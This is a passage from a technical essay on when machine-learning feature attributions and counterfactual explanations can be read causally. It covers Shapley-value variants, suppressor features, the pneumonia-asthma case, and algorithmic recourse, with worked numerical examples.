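For the general case, Zhao and Hastie replace the last two facts with Pearl's back-door criterion. A back-door path is a chain of arrows connecting the feature to the outcome, in which the first arrow points into the feature and the rest can point either way. The other inputs must block every such path, and none of them may be affected by the feature, directly or indirectly.

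Treatment might instead cause severe illness, which the hospital's table cannot rule out. Treating everyone would then raise deaths, but the plot would look the same because it leaves out the harm treatment does by making patients sicker. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show "natural direct effects", the effects of changing one input while the others keep the values they already had.

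Analysts sometimes want to measure a direct effect. Zhao and Hastie examined 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, and the Japanese cars travelled furthest per gallon. American engines were on average more than twice as large as Japanese ones, so the gap might not reflect better technology. When Zhao and Hastie changed the country of origin in a fitted model while keeping engine size and the other inputs fixed, the Japanese cars' advantage became small.

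Their result is the best support for reading an explanation causally, but it takes the causal graph as given. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out that observational data alone cannot confirm or refute that the back-door criterion holds. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that the causal assumptions in their examples rest on their judgement.

An accurate model can also be hard to get. Zhao and Hastie fitted three algorithms to the same car data and got different estimates of how acceleration affects fuel economy. The mistake about ad spend in the renewal study also came from an inaccurate model. Usage and the time since the last upgrade block every back-door path between ad spend and renewal, so a perfect model's partial dependence plot for ad spend would have been flat.

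### Inputs that are effects of the outcome

Anything that happens because of the outcome can be an excellent predictor of it. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases with nine variables, including an outcome Y and one of its consequences, H. The most relevant equations are:

- D ← −2 × X + noise
- Y ← 2 × K − D + noise
- H ← 0.5 × Y + noise

Raising X by one unit lowers D by two and therefore raises Y by two. The correlation between X and Y is 0.92. But when Vowels trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on all eight predictors, the Shapley values were very low for every predictor except H, which has no causal effect on Y. The forest's built-in importance scores showed the same pattern.

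The equations show why H, a consequence of Y, is so useful for predicting Y. Predicting Y from its two direct causes, K and D, leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and so does predicting it as 2 × H. The best linear prediction therefore averages these two predictions, which halves the coefficients of the causes, from 2 to 1 for K and from −1 to −0.5 for D. The coefficient of X is zero because X adds no information about Y once we know K and D.

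In Vowels's experiments, linear regression and a neural network behaved roughly as this calculation suggests. K, D and H were highly important in both models, and X was unimportant. X remained unimportant when Vowels removed H, because D was still included. It became important in these models only when Vowels removed both H and D, and the random forest then favoured G, a consequence of D that has no effect on Y.

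A low score for X is defensible if the score is meant to measure direct effects, since X affects Y only through D. But someone who wants to change Y might wrongly conclude that changing X wouldn't help. To avoid this mistake, an analyst would need to know which inputs to leave out, which again depends on the causal graph.

As a control, Vowels simulated eight independent causes with equal effects, and every method rated them about equally. The errors in the other dataset therefore came from its causal structure.

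### Suppressors and watermarks

A suppressor is a feature that helps prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose that a skin thermometer shows a patient's fever in degrees above normal, plus 0.1 for every degree by which the room is warmer than 20°C. Room temperature averages 20°C and is unrelated to how ill the patients are. A model that receives both numbers can calculate the fever exactly:

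fever = reading − 0.1 × (room temperature − 20)

If the thermometer shows 2 in a room at 30°C, the model correctly predicts a fever of 1 degree. The interventional Shapley value of room temperature is −1. That value describes the model accurately, but as a claim about the world it would imply that heating the ward lowers fevers. Room temperature doesn't correlate with fever, so checking the correlation would expose the mistake here.

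Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite theory and experiments showing that popular attribution methods regularly give importance to suppressors. They then tested whether attributions can distinguish an informative feature from an uninformative one. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced set, it appeared in half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. A model might still learn to subtract it, as with a suppressor. The third set had no watermarks.

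Image classifiers trained on the confounded set relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 on the balanced set. Classifiers trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods and measured how much importance each assigned to the watermarked area, relative to the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever set the classifier had been trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the classifier was trained on the confounded or the balanced set explained only 2% to 3%.

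Suppression doesn't explain the pattern well either. If it did, classifiers trained on the balanced set should have put more importance on watermarks than those trained without watermarks, but the opposite happened. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. As evidence, they note that the attributions resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier.

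That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. Classifiers trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 on the balanced set, which suggests that the watermark affected their outputs and that some of the importance assigned to it may have been warranted. The study also used only one type of network and the default settings of each method. Still, anyone who concluded from a highlighted watermark that the classifier had learned a false link between watermarks and dogs would have been right about one set of classifiers and wrong about the other two. An attribution may therefore not show what the model learned, and an inference from a highlighted feature to a cause in the world can fail for that reason alone.

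### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

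The data did contain this pattern. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below average. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives a more tentative explanation, in which doctors judged that these patients were probably admitted at once and probably also sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing.

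If the doctors were right, the missing variable was care, which lies on the causal path from asthma to death and so is not a confounder. Asthma may really have lowered the death rate under the hospitals' existing practice, by leading to better care. But the project's aim was to find out who could safely stay out of hospital, and sending patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that protected them.

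The project staff chose logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could see its weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns nobody could see.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients. Their new model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care.

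The readable model exposed a pattern that could have killed people, but it did not contain the reason for the pattern. Doctors supplied the reason, and they also had to supply the correction. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors can't get the right height for the new curve from the records if those mostly describe patients who had received intensive care.

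People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. In the renewal study, the results for bugs and discounts were suspicious for the same reason. The result for ad spend was just as wrong, but people expect advertising to work, so a company might have discovered the mistake only after spending the money.

### Attributions as suggestions for experiments

A more modest use of attributions is to suggest what to test. Zhao and Hastie say partial dependence plots can raise causal hypotheses for a more careful study to check. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* similarly treats the causal graphs researchers extract from predictive models as a starting point. It says these graphs are likely to miss confounders and often be wrong.

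This defence is reasonable for false leads, because an experiment will correct them. A trial with random discounts would show that discounts help. Chen and colleagues' gene simulation, which had no hidden confounders, also supports this use. But a company that tested the features in SHAP's order would have wasted two of its first three trials on features with no effect.

Omissions are more serious, because nobody runs an experiment on a variable missing from the list. In Vowels's data, a researcher who trusted the random forest would have tested H and ignored X. Vowels recommends looking at each variable's association with the outcome separately, which would have kept X on the list. But two variables with no effect on Y correlate with it at 0.91 and −0.93, while K, a direct cause, has the weakest correlation, at −0.59. K ranks near the top by the neural network's Shapley values. It therefore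 seems better to draw candidates from both correlations and Shapley values than to rely on either alone.

The harm a bad suggestion does also depends on whether anyone can test it with an experiment. A subscription company can randomise its discounts within a week, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care is usually unethical. For example, no hospital could ethically have tested the asthma rule by sending patients with asthma home.

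## What does a known causal graph add to feature attributions?

A manager who had the causal graph of the simulated subscription business would know that advertising has no effect on renewals. But the SHAP values would stay the same, because the ordinary Shapley formula doesn't use a graph. Some newer methods use the graph in the value function v, which gives the expected output when only some of the features are known. Others use it to restrict the orders in which the formula adds the features.

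### What it means to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proposed averaging the model's output over people who share the known values. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximated it by drawing the missing inputs from everyone. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that drawing from everyone is correct and should replace the original definition.

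They distinguish a person's features from the numbers entered into the model. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can enter any number and change one input without changing the others. She therefore doesn't need to know how the features affect one another in the world to measure an input's effect on the output. They add that averaging over people who share the known values can credit an input the model ignores, as it did with neighbourhood wealth in the income-based score.

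Janzing and colleagues' version is usually called the marginal Shapley value, and Lundberg and Lee's the conditional Shapley value. Chen and colleagues compared them as the interventional and observational values, respectively. "Marginal" and "conditional" are clearer here because some of the rival methods also use interventions, but on the world rather than on the model's inputs.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige object to marginal values, as Aas and colleagues do, because the method can create impossible people, such as a "husband" who has "never married" in their census data. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may mean little.

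*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) raises a different objection, that changing a feature in the world usually changes others too. Its value function sets the known features by intervention and lets everything downstream respond. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the intervention but replaces the model's output f with the real outcome Y.

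| Shapley value | v(S) for a set S of known features | Where the other features come from | Needs a causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Everyone in the data | No |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | People who happen to share the values in S | No |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | The world after someone sets the features in S | Yes |
| do-Shapley | E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)] | The world after someone sets the features in S | Yes |

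*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how conditional and causal values differ. Suppose a model predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Learning that an employee has a degree changes our estimate of both her age and her seniority, so the conditional value function adjusts both. Giving her a degree might raise her seniority but would not change her age, so the causal value function adjusts only seniority. The marginal value function adjusts neither.

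### One prediction under different graphs

X₁ and X₂ from the normal example each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A model computes f = 2 × X₂, and we want to explain its prediction for X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3. The prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0, so the two scores must sum to 6.

Every method that explains f gives v = 0 when neither feature is known and v = 6 when X₂ is known, with or without X₁. The methods can differ only in v({X₁}), the expected output when X₁ alone is known. X₁ adds v({X₁}) if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is half of v({X₁}).

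- **Marginal.** The model ignores X₁, so v({X₁}) is 0. The scores for X₁ and X₂ are (0, 6).
- **Conditional.** Among cases where X₁ is 2, the mean of X₂ is 1, so v({X₁}) is 2. The scores are (1, 5).
- **Causal, if X₁ causes X₂.** Setting X₁ to 2 raises the mean of X₂ to 1, so the scores are again (1, 5).
- **Causal, if X₂ causes X₁.** Setting X₁ to 2 leaves X₂ alone, so the scores are (0, 6). They are the same if a hidden common cause produces the correlation.

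Asymmetric Shapley values use the graph differently. Frye and colleagues keep the conditional value function but allow only orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂, X₁ must come first and gets the full 2 points, leaving 4 for X₂. If X₂ causes X₁, X₂ comes first and gets all 6.

| True relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
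|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| X₂ causes X₁ | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Hidden common cause | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |

The model and the data are the same in all three rows. The causal scores change from (1, 5) to (0, 6) only because the analyst supplied a different graph. The graph is an input to the explanation, so the explanation can't be evidence for it.

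In the last row, the asymmetric method attributes one point too many to X₁. Heskes and colleagues point out that the method treats two features with no known causal order the same way, whether they affect each other or only share a cause. Their own method needs a rough causal order rather than a complete graph, but for each group of features that the order leaves tied, the analyst must specify which of the two cases applies.

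The table also shows that the conditional values, (1, 5), are the average of (2, 4) and (0, 6), the asymmetric values for the two possible directions of the arrow. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) derives this result. The average is a reasonable summary for someone who is sure that one feature affects the other but doesn't know which, so the paper goes a little too far in concluding that nobody should use conditional values when features are correlated. The average is a poor summary, however, if the features merely share a cause, because X₁ then has no influence on the prediction.

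### Dividing the credit along a chain

Attribution methods can give a feature different scores even when they use the same causal graph. If X₁ causes X₂, the causal method gives X₁ a score of 1 and the asymmetric method gives it a score of 2.

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model on the season, the weather and the long-term trend, and supplied the causal method with the assumption that season affects weather. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature.

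Heskes and colleagues consider the marginal explanation counterintuitive, because people judge a temperature against what is normal for the time of year. But it may describe the model accurately. If the model responds mainly to temperature, two days with the same temperature should get similar explanations. The causal values add a fact about the world, that the season influences the temperature.

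They also split each causal score into a direct part, which comes from the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect part, which comes from its influence on other features. In the example where X₁ causes X₂, the one point for X₁ is entirely indirect, which shows that the model itself ignores X₁.

The asymmetric method is more sensitive to the graph. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads. When the output is 1, each toss gets a score of 0.25. If an analyst places the first toss before the second in the causal order, even though it has no effect on the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 0.5, because the first toss alone doesn't help predict the output. The causal scores stay at 0.25 each.

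*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) criticises causal Shapley values for not separating a variable's own contribution from what it inherits from its causes. X₁ accounts for 1 (0.5 × 2) of X₂'s value of 3, and the noise in X₂ accounts for the other 2. The model doubles both parts, so 2 of the resulting 6 points originate with X₁ and 4 with X₂. The causal Shapley value of 5 for X₂ therefore includes 1 point that came from X₁.

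Shapley flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduced in 2021, avoids the choice by attributing a prediction to the edges of the causal graph. In this linear example, the edge from X₁ to X₂ would carry 2 points, the noise in X₂ would add 4, and the edge from X₂ to the output would carry all 6. A reader can then see both where the credit originates and what the model responds to, but an edge missing from the graph can't receive any credit.

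Sometimes the purpose of an explanation determines the order of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which leaves one in every 495 possible orderings. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. That is more than it may seem, since always predicting the more common income class would be right for 76% of the people.

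For questions about discrimination, Frye and colleagues place some effects before their causes in the feature orderings used to compute scores. Suppose a college allows gender to influence admissions only through the applicant's choice of department. If department comes before gender in every ordering, the score for gender measures only what it adds once the department is known. A nonzero score then suggests that gender influences admissions through a route the college doesn't permit. The analyst has to make an ethical judgement about which routes are fair before computing the scores.

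### Explaining the real outcome

Causal Shapley values use a causal graph of real-world variables to explain a model's output. Every input is a cause of that output, even if it has no influence on the outcome the model predicts. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how much this difference matters when a feature is an effect of the outcome.

The model described earlier corrects a skin thermometer for the warmth of the room. With a reading of 2 in a room at 30°C, the marginal value of room temperature was −1. Its causal value is the average of its effects in two orders. If someone warms the room first, the reading rises by 1 and the model subtracts 1, so the prediction stays the same. If someone fixes the reading at 2 first, warming the room lowers the prediction by 1. The causal value is therefore −0.5, even though simply heating the ward would not change the prediction.

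Room temperature and the thermometer reading both have a do-Shapley value of 0 for the patient's actual fever, because changing either one doesn't change the fever. To get this right, the analyst had to supply the causal graph and ask about the real outcome instead of the model's output.

In the normal example, suppose that the best prediction of an outcome Y from both features is 2 × X₂. Three graphs fit the data equally well, and for X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3 they give different do-Shapley values:

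- X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y: (1, 5)
- X₂ causes both X₁ and Y: (0, 6)
- Y causes X₂, which causes X₁: (0, 0)

The three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, so PC could not choose between them even with unlimited data.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores must add up to the total effect of setting all the features. A feature with no causal influence must get zero, and features with the same influence must get equal scores. The scores of any group of features must also approximate the effect of setting that group, by a weighted least-squares criterion. In simulations with three known graphs, feature rankings based on estimated do-Shapley values had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true ranking, compared with −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for rankings based on conditional Shapley values.

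Their opening example is the subscription business, with customer need among the recorded features. In Dillon and colleagues' version, need is hidden and affects both discounts and renewals, so the company can't identify the effect of discounts from its records even if it knows the whole graph. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable only if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be identified. The hidden confounder of one feature therefore leaves every feature's score undetermined, unless the company runs an experiment or assumes more about the equations.

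Do-Shapley values can also leave part of an individual outcome unexplained. They add up to the change in the average outcome when someone sets the features to that individual's values. If X₂ causes Y and the actual outcome is 7, the values still sum to 6. Parafita and colleagues show that the remaining 1 is due to the noise in Y, provided that this noise is additive and that Y shares no hidden causes with the features.

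### Computing do-Shapley values

With 20 features, the formula needs the effects of more than a million different interventions. Jung and colleagues estimate each effect with a statistical formula derived from the graph, and on a complicated graph different interventions can need different formulas. Parafita and colleagues instead fit a single SCM with the known graph's arrows to the data and simulate every intervention in it. This SCM gives the right answer for every identifiable effect if it matches the graph and the distribution of the data, even if its equations differ from the real ones.

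To test this, Parafita and colleagues generated data from their own SCM so they could calculate the true scores. They repeated the test 30 times with 1,000 cases each. SCMs that fitted the data better gave more accurate scores, and a purely linear one did worst. The method also worked with one hidden confounder, in a graph where the scores were still identifiable. They also applied it to two real datasets, but the simulation is the better test of accuracy because the true scores for real data are unknown.

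They also found a way to skip some interventions. If X₁ affects Y only through X₂, setting both has the same effect on Y as setting X₂ alone. In random graphs with about a quarter of the possible arrows, these shortcuts made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every intervention afresh, and twice as fast as storing and reusing results. With 100 variables, the gain was much smaller, with one case taking about 21 minutes to explain instead of 26. The shortcuts don't help if every feature affects the target directly, as when a model uses all of them as inputs.

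Witter and colleagues take the idea further by listing all the interventions that have distinct effects and evaluating each one once. Depending on the graph, the number of such interventions ranges from the number of features to the number of possible feature sets. In 156 tabular datasets from the TALENT collection, it was often well below the maximum. Once their method had evaluated them all, its error fell to the level of rounding error. Standard estimators still had noticeable errors with twice as many evaluations.

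This precision is relative to a graph that may be wrong. Nobody knows the true graphs of the TALENT datasets, so Witter and colleagues used a discovery algorithm to find an equivalence class for each one, picked a graph from it and treated it as the true graph. Some arrows may therefore be arbitrary choices between directions that fit the data equally well. In the normal example, such a choice decides whether X₁ gets a score of 1 or 0. They leave the question of how sensitive the scores are to errors in the graph to future work.

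### When the graph is an estimate

Causal SHAP doesn't ask the analyst for a graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, estimate one from the same data in four steps:

1. Run PC to find the graph.
2. Use a method called IDA to estimate the strength of each arrow by regression. Where PC leaves a direction open, IDA estimates the effects under each graph in the equivalence class, and Causal SHAP takes the mean.
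3. Compute causal Shapley values from the graph, and multiply each by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the real outcome.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to the gap between this prediction and the average.

Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress each raise both coffee consumption and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee has no effect on the risk. PC recovered the correct graph. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while a version of SHAP that treats features as independent gave it 1.82.

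Ng and colleagues count coffee's score of 0 as a success, which is right if the score is meant to describe the causes of lung cancer. But the other score suggests that the model relied on coffee consumption, and Causal SHAP hides this. The third step removes coffee because it doesn't affect cancer, and the fourth reassigns its share of the prediction to smoking and stress, so the final scores don't cleanly describe either the model or the disease. The reference scores don't resolve this problem, because Ng and colleagues obtained them by running SHAP without coffee among the features.

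The normal example shows what happens when an arrow is wrong. Suppose X₂ really causes both X₁ and Y. With the correct graph, X₁ has no path to Y, so Causal SHAP gives (0, 6). Now suppose the estimated graph has the arrow from X₁ to X₂ instead.

- The causal Shapley values change from (0, 6) to (1, 5).
- The estimated effect of X₁ on Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and that of X₂ is 2. Their shares are one third and two thirds.
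- Multiplying the values by the shares gives 0.33 and 3.33, and rescaling them to sum to 6 gives about (0.55, 5.45).

The error is smaller than in the causal Shapley values, but X₁ now appears to influence an outcome that it doesn't affect. PC wouldn't normally orient this edge, since it can't determine the direction here. The mean effect from IDA is no safer, because it averages over graphs in which X₁ affects Y and graphs in which it doesn't.

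A mistake about which edges exist can do more damage. In the earlier drug example, where two influences cancel exactly, PC returns a graph in which neither dose nor severity has a path to symptoms. Every total effect is then zero, and the shares in the third step are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero. Even without exact cancellation, PC can miss a weak edge in a small sample, which can reduce a real cause's score to zero.

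Results on real data don't show whether the estimated graphs were good enough. Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on medical datasets for irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, adding features to a model from the highest-ranked down and measuring how well it predicted. Causal SHAP scored highest on the main accuracy measure in both, but only by 0.8594 to 0.8589 and by 0.6271 to 0.6263. Scores varied between runs by about 0.02, so these leads mean little. The test also measures prediction, which a symptom of the disease could improve as easily as a cause could.

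### The case for marginal values

Marginal values avoid all these problems because they need no graph. They are the better choice if a bank wants to know whether its model responds to an applicant's postcode. Anyone with access to the model can check them by changing the postcode and running it again. A causal value could be nonzero even if the model never used the postcode, as with X₁ in the normal example, and an auditor might wrongly accuse the bank of using it.

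Their weakness is that the applicant may want to know how a degree would change her predicted salary. That answer should include the effect of any promotion the degree might bring, which only a causal model can supply. Bucur (2025), who co-wrote *Causal Shapley Values*, recommends using causal information when it is available and the goal is to explain the process that generated the data. Such information may be unavailable for medical records, where few pairs of features are as easy to put in causal order as season and temperature.

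The impossible combinations that Frye and colleagues object to are a more awkward problem, because they affect marginal values even when the question is only about the model. How the model responds to a husband who has never married is a fact about the software, but it may never matter to a customer. Causal values don't fully avoid this problem. In the thermometer example, fixing the reading at 2 and then changing the room temperature also creates cases that would rarely or never occur.

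It therefore seems sensible to report marginal values and the causal graph alongside any causal values. A reader who doubts that X₁ causes X₂ can then reject the causal scores (1, 5) and still learn from the marginal scores (0, 6) that the model uses only X₂.

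## When does a counterfactual explanation say what would really have happened?

Shapley values divide up the credit for a prediction. An applicant rejected for a loan may care more about what would have got her approved, and a counterfactual explanation seems to provide that directly. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), organisations also favour these explanations because they are easy to understand and help them comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

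But these explanations leave the rest of her file unchanged, and a real rise in income might have affected her savings too.

### The nearest change and the cheapest action

The search for the smallest change that reverses a decision goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in 2017.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if income plus savings, in thousands, is at least 100. An applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 20, so she is 20 short. A counterfactual search that can change only her income returns an income of 80.

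Now suppose that people save part of what they earn:

savings ← 0.3 × income + u

The applicant's savings of 20 consist of 18 from her income and a personal term u of 2. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense keeps u at 2, sets a new income and recomputes her savings. The bank would approve her once 1.3 × income + 2 reaches 100, which happens at an income of about 75.4. She needs to earn only 15.4 more, because the higher income would also raise her savings to 24.6.

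In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use a similar example to argue that advice should come from the second calculation. Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Their bank gives savings five times the weight of income, and counting the knock-on effects reduces the raise the applicant needs from $25,000 to $10,000. They replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and would change the decision after all the knock-on effects.

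In both loan examples, the nearest-change advice works but takes more effort than necessary, and in other cases it can fail. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that wants a higher rice yield and can choose only where to plant. A model might predict a better yield at a higher altitude with everything else equal, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so moving higher might not improve the yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a nearest-change explanation is sure to work only if the features a person changes don't affect any of the others. Raising savings by 20 meets this condition in the loan example, since savings don't affect income.

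In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed counterfactual methods that work with any model and found that they were not based on a formal theory of causation. They concluded that the major methods produce spurious correlations rather than causes and effects. This seems too strong as a claim about the model, because rerunning the model with a changed input is an experiment that shows how its output depends on that input. The criticism is fair when someone uses the explanation to infer what would have happened if the applicant's circumstances had really been different.

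### Advice without the true equations

The figure of 15.4 is only as accurate as the savings equation. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, even if they know the causal graph.

To see why, suppose that positive and negative values of u are equally common, and that u changes sign once a person's income passes 70. People who save unusually much on a low income would then save unusually little on a high one. The distribution of savings at each income would stay the same, so the bank's records would not change, and neither would the results of a randomised trial that compared different people at different incomes. But the applicant would end up with savings of 20.6 instead of 24.6, and the bank would turn her down again.

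The table shows her income plus savings after two possible raises. She needs 100.

| How her savings respond to a raise | After a raise of 15.4 | After a raise of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| They rise by 0.3 per unit, and u stays at 2 | 100 | 106 |
| They rise by 0.3 per unit, but u changes sign at 70 | 96 | 102 |
| They don't respond, because a hidden common cause produced the correlation | 95.4 | 100 |
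| They fall by 0.2 per unit, because the better job is in an expensive city | 92.3 | 96 |

The larger raise, which ignores causes, succeeds in three of the four cases. The smaller raise, which is based on the causal model, succeeds only if the equation is exactly right, so it is riskier in this example. That would change if the main danger were a harmful side effect, as in the last row, because only a causal model could predict one.

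Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. The first assumes that each variable equals some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, an assumption that excludes the case in which u changes sign. It then averages over the functions that could have produced the data.

The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. If u is normally distributed among such people, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a raise of 15.4 would be enough for only 16% of them, those with a u of at least 2. A 95% chance of approval would take a raise of about 19.5, which removes most of the saving from using a causal model. In the experiments, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than non-probabilistic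 methods did.

Both methods still depend on a correct graph. If a hidden common cause produced the correlation between income and savings, a raise of 19.5 would leave the applicant at 99.5. Advice about a future application also assumes that the equations and the bank's model won't change before she applies.

### Which cause was at work

Some people want to know why a decision went against them, even if they can't do anything about it. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her.

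If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, for bad credit. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. The smallest change that reverses the decision therefore alters both her sex and her credit, so a nearest-change explanation would mention her credit, although the bank never looked at it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "actual causes" for such cases. It concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that type. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

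1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the fact would have changed the outcome, provided that some set of other variables (possibly empty) kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets the second condition.

The bank never checked Alice's credit, so she did not fail a credit check. If we hold this fixed and change her gender, the bank's rules give her the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection. Her credit is not an actual cause, because improving it would not have led to approval, whichever facts we hold fixed.

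This fits the common view of who was at fault, but it doesn't describe what would have happened, because a man with Alice's credit would have failed the check. To find out which of two possible routes led to the rejection, Halpern's definition uses a situation that the bank's rules make impossible.

Sander Beckers has proposed an alternative account in which, as Urbaniak and colleagues summarise it, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the outcome.

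### From a verdict to a score

Halpern's definition gives only a yes or a no, and checking it can mean searching through exponentially many sets of variables to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues published an alternative in September 2026 that uses random sampling. Their method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), needs a causal model that can simulate counterfactuals. It works roughly as follows:

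1. Randomly choose some possible causes and some other variables to hold at their actual values.
2. Simulate the case with the possible causes unchanged, and record whether the outcome still occurs.
3. Simulate it again with different values for the possible causes, and record whether the outcome changes.
4. Repeat many times, and average the results into a score for each cause.

PCI's scores agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a synthetic model. The exhaustive search exceeded the 60-minute limit at 17 variables. PCI still identified the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables stays fixed, and the analyst has to choose how likely each combination is.

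That choice can decide the ranking. In a second version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and 90% of the women who pass. If Alice had been a man with the same bad credit, her chance of a loan would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. If she had been a woman with good credit, it would have been 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Standard measures based on these probabilities therefore rank credit above gender. PCI does the same if it holds nothing fixed, but it ranks gender above credit if it holds fixed facts such as that Alice didn't fail a check.

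Urbaniak and colleagues regard gender as the right answer, and it is a good answer to why the bank rejected Alice. If the bank's records show that it never checked her credit, good credit would not have changed that decision. But if she improves her credit and applies again, the bank might check it this time, and her chance of a loan would be 18%. The ranking that PCI was designed to correct is more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

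PCI takes its causal model as given. Urbaniak and colleagues write that they do not settle the prior question of whether the data identify that model. They applied PCI to a deployed valuation model with components trained on millions of data points. SHAP concentrated the credit on a few variables near the end of the causal chain, while PCI spread it over those variables' causes. The true scores are unknown, so this result shows that the methods differ but not which is more accurate.

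Even a correct causal model helps only if the explanation method uses it. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) shows that existing methods don't always produce causal explanations, even when they are given a structural causal model. The paper's own algorithm starts at the variable to be explained, follows the model's arrows backwards and compares each cause with its population average. For an elderly patient named Hans, it produces the explanation that his mobility is poor because his health is poor, mostly due to his age, although he eats well. The explanation doesn't include an estimate of how mobile Hans would be if he were younger or healthier.

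### Which pixels are enough for a label

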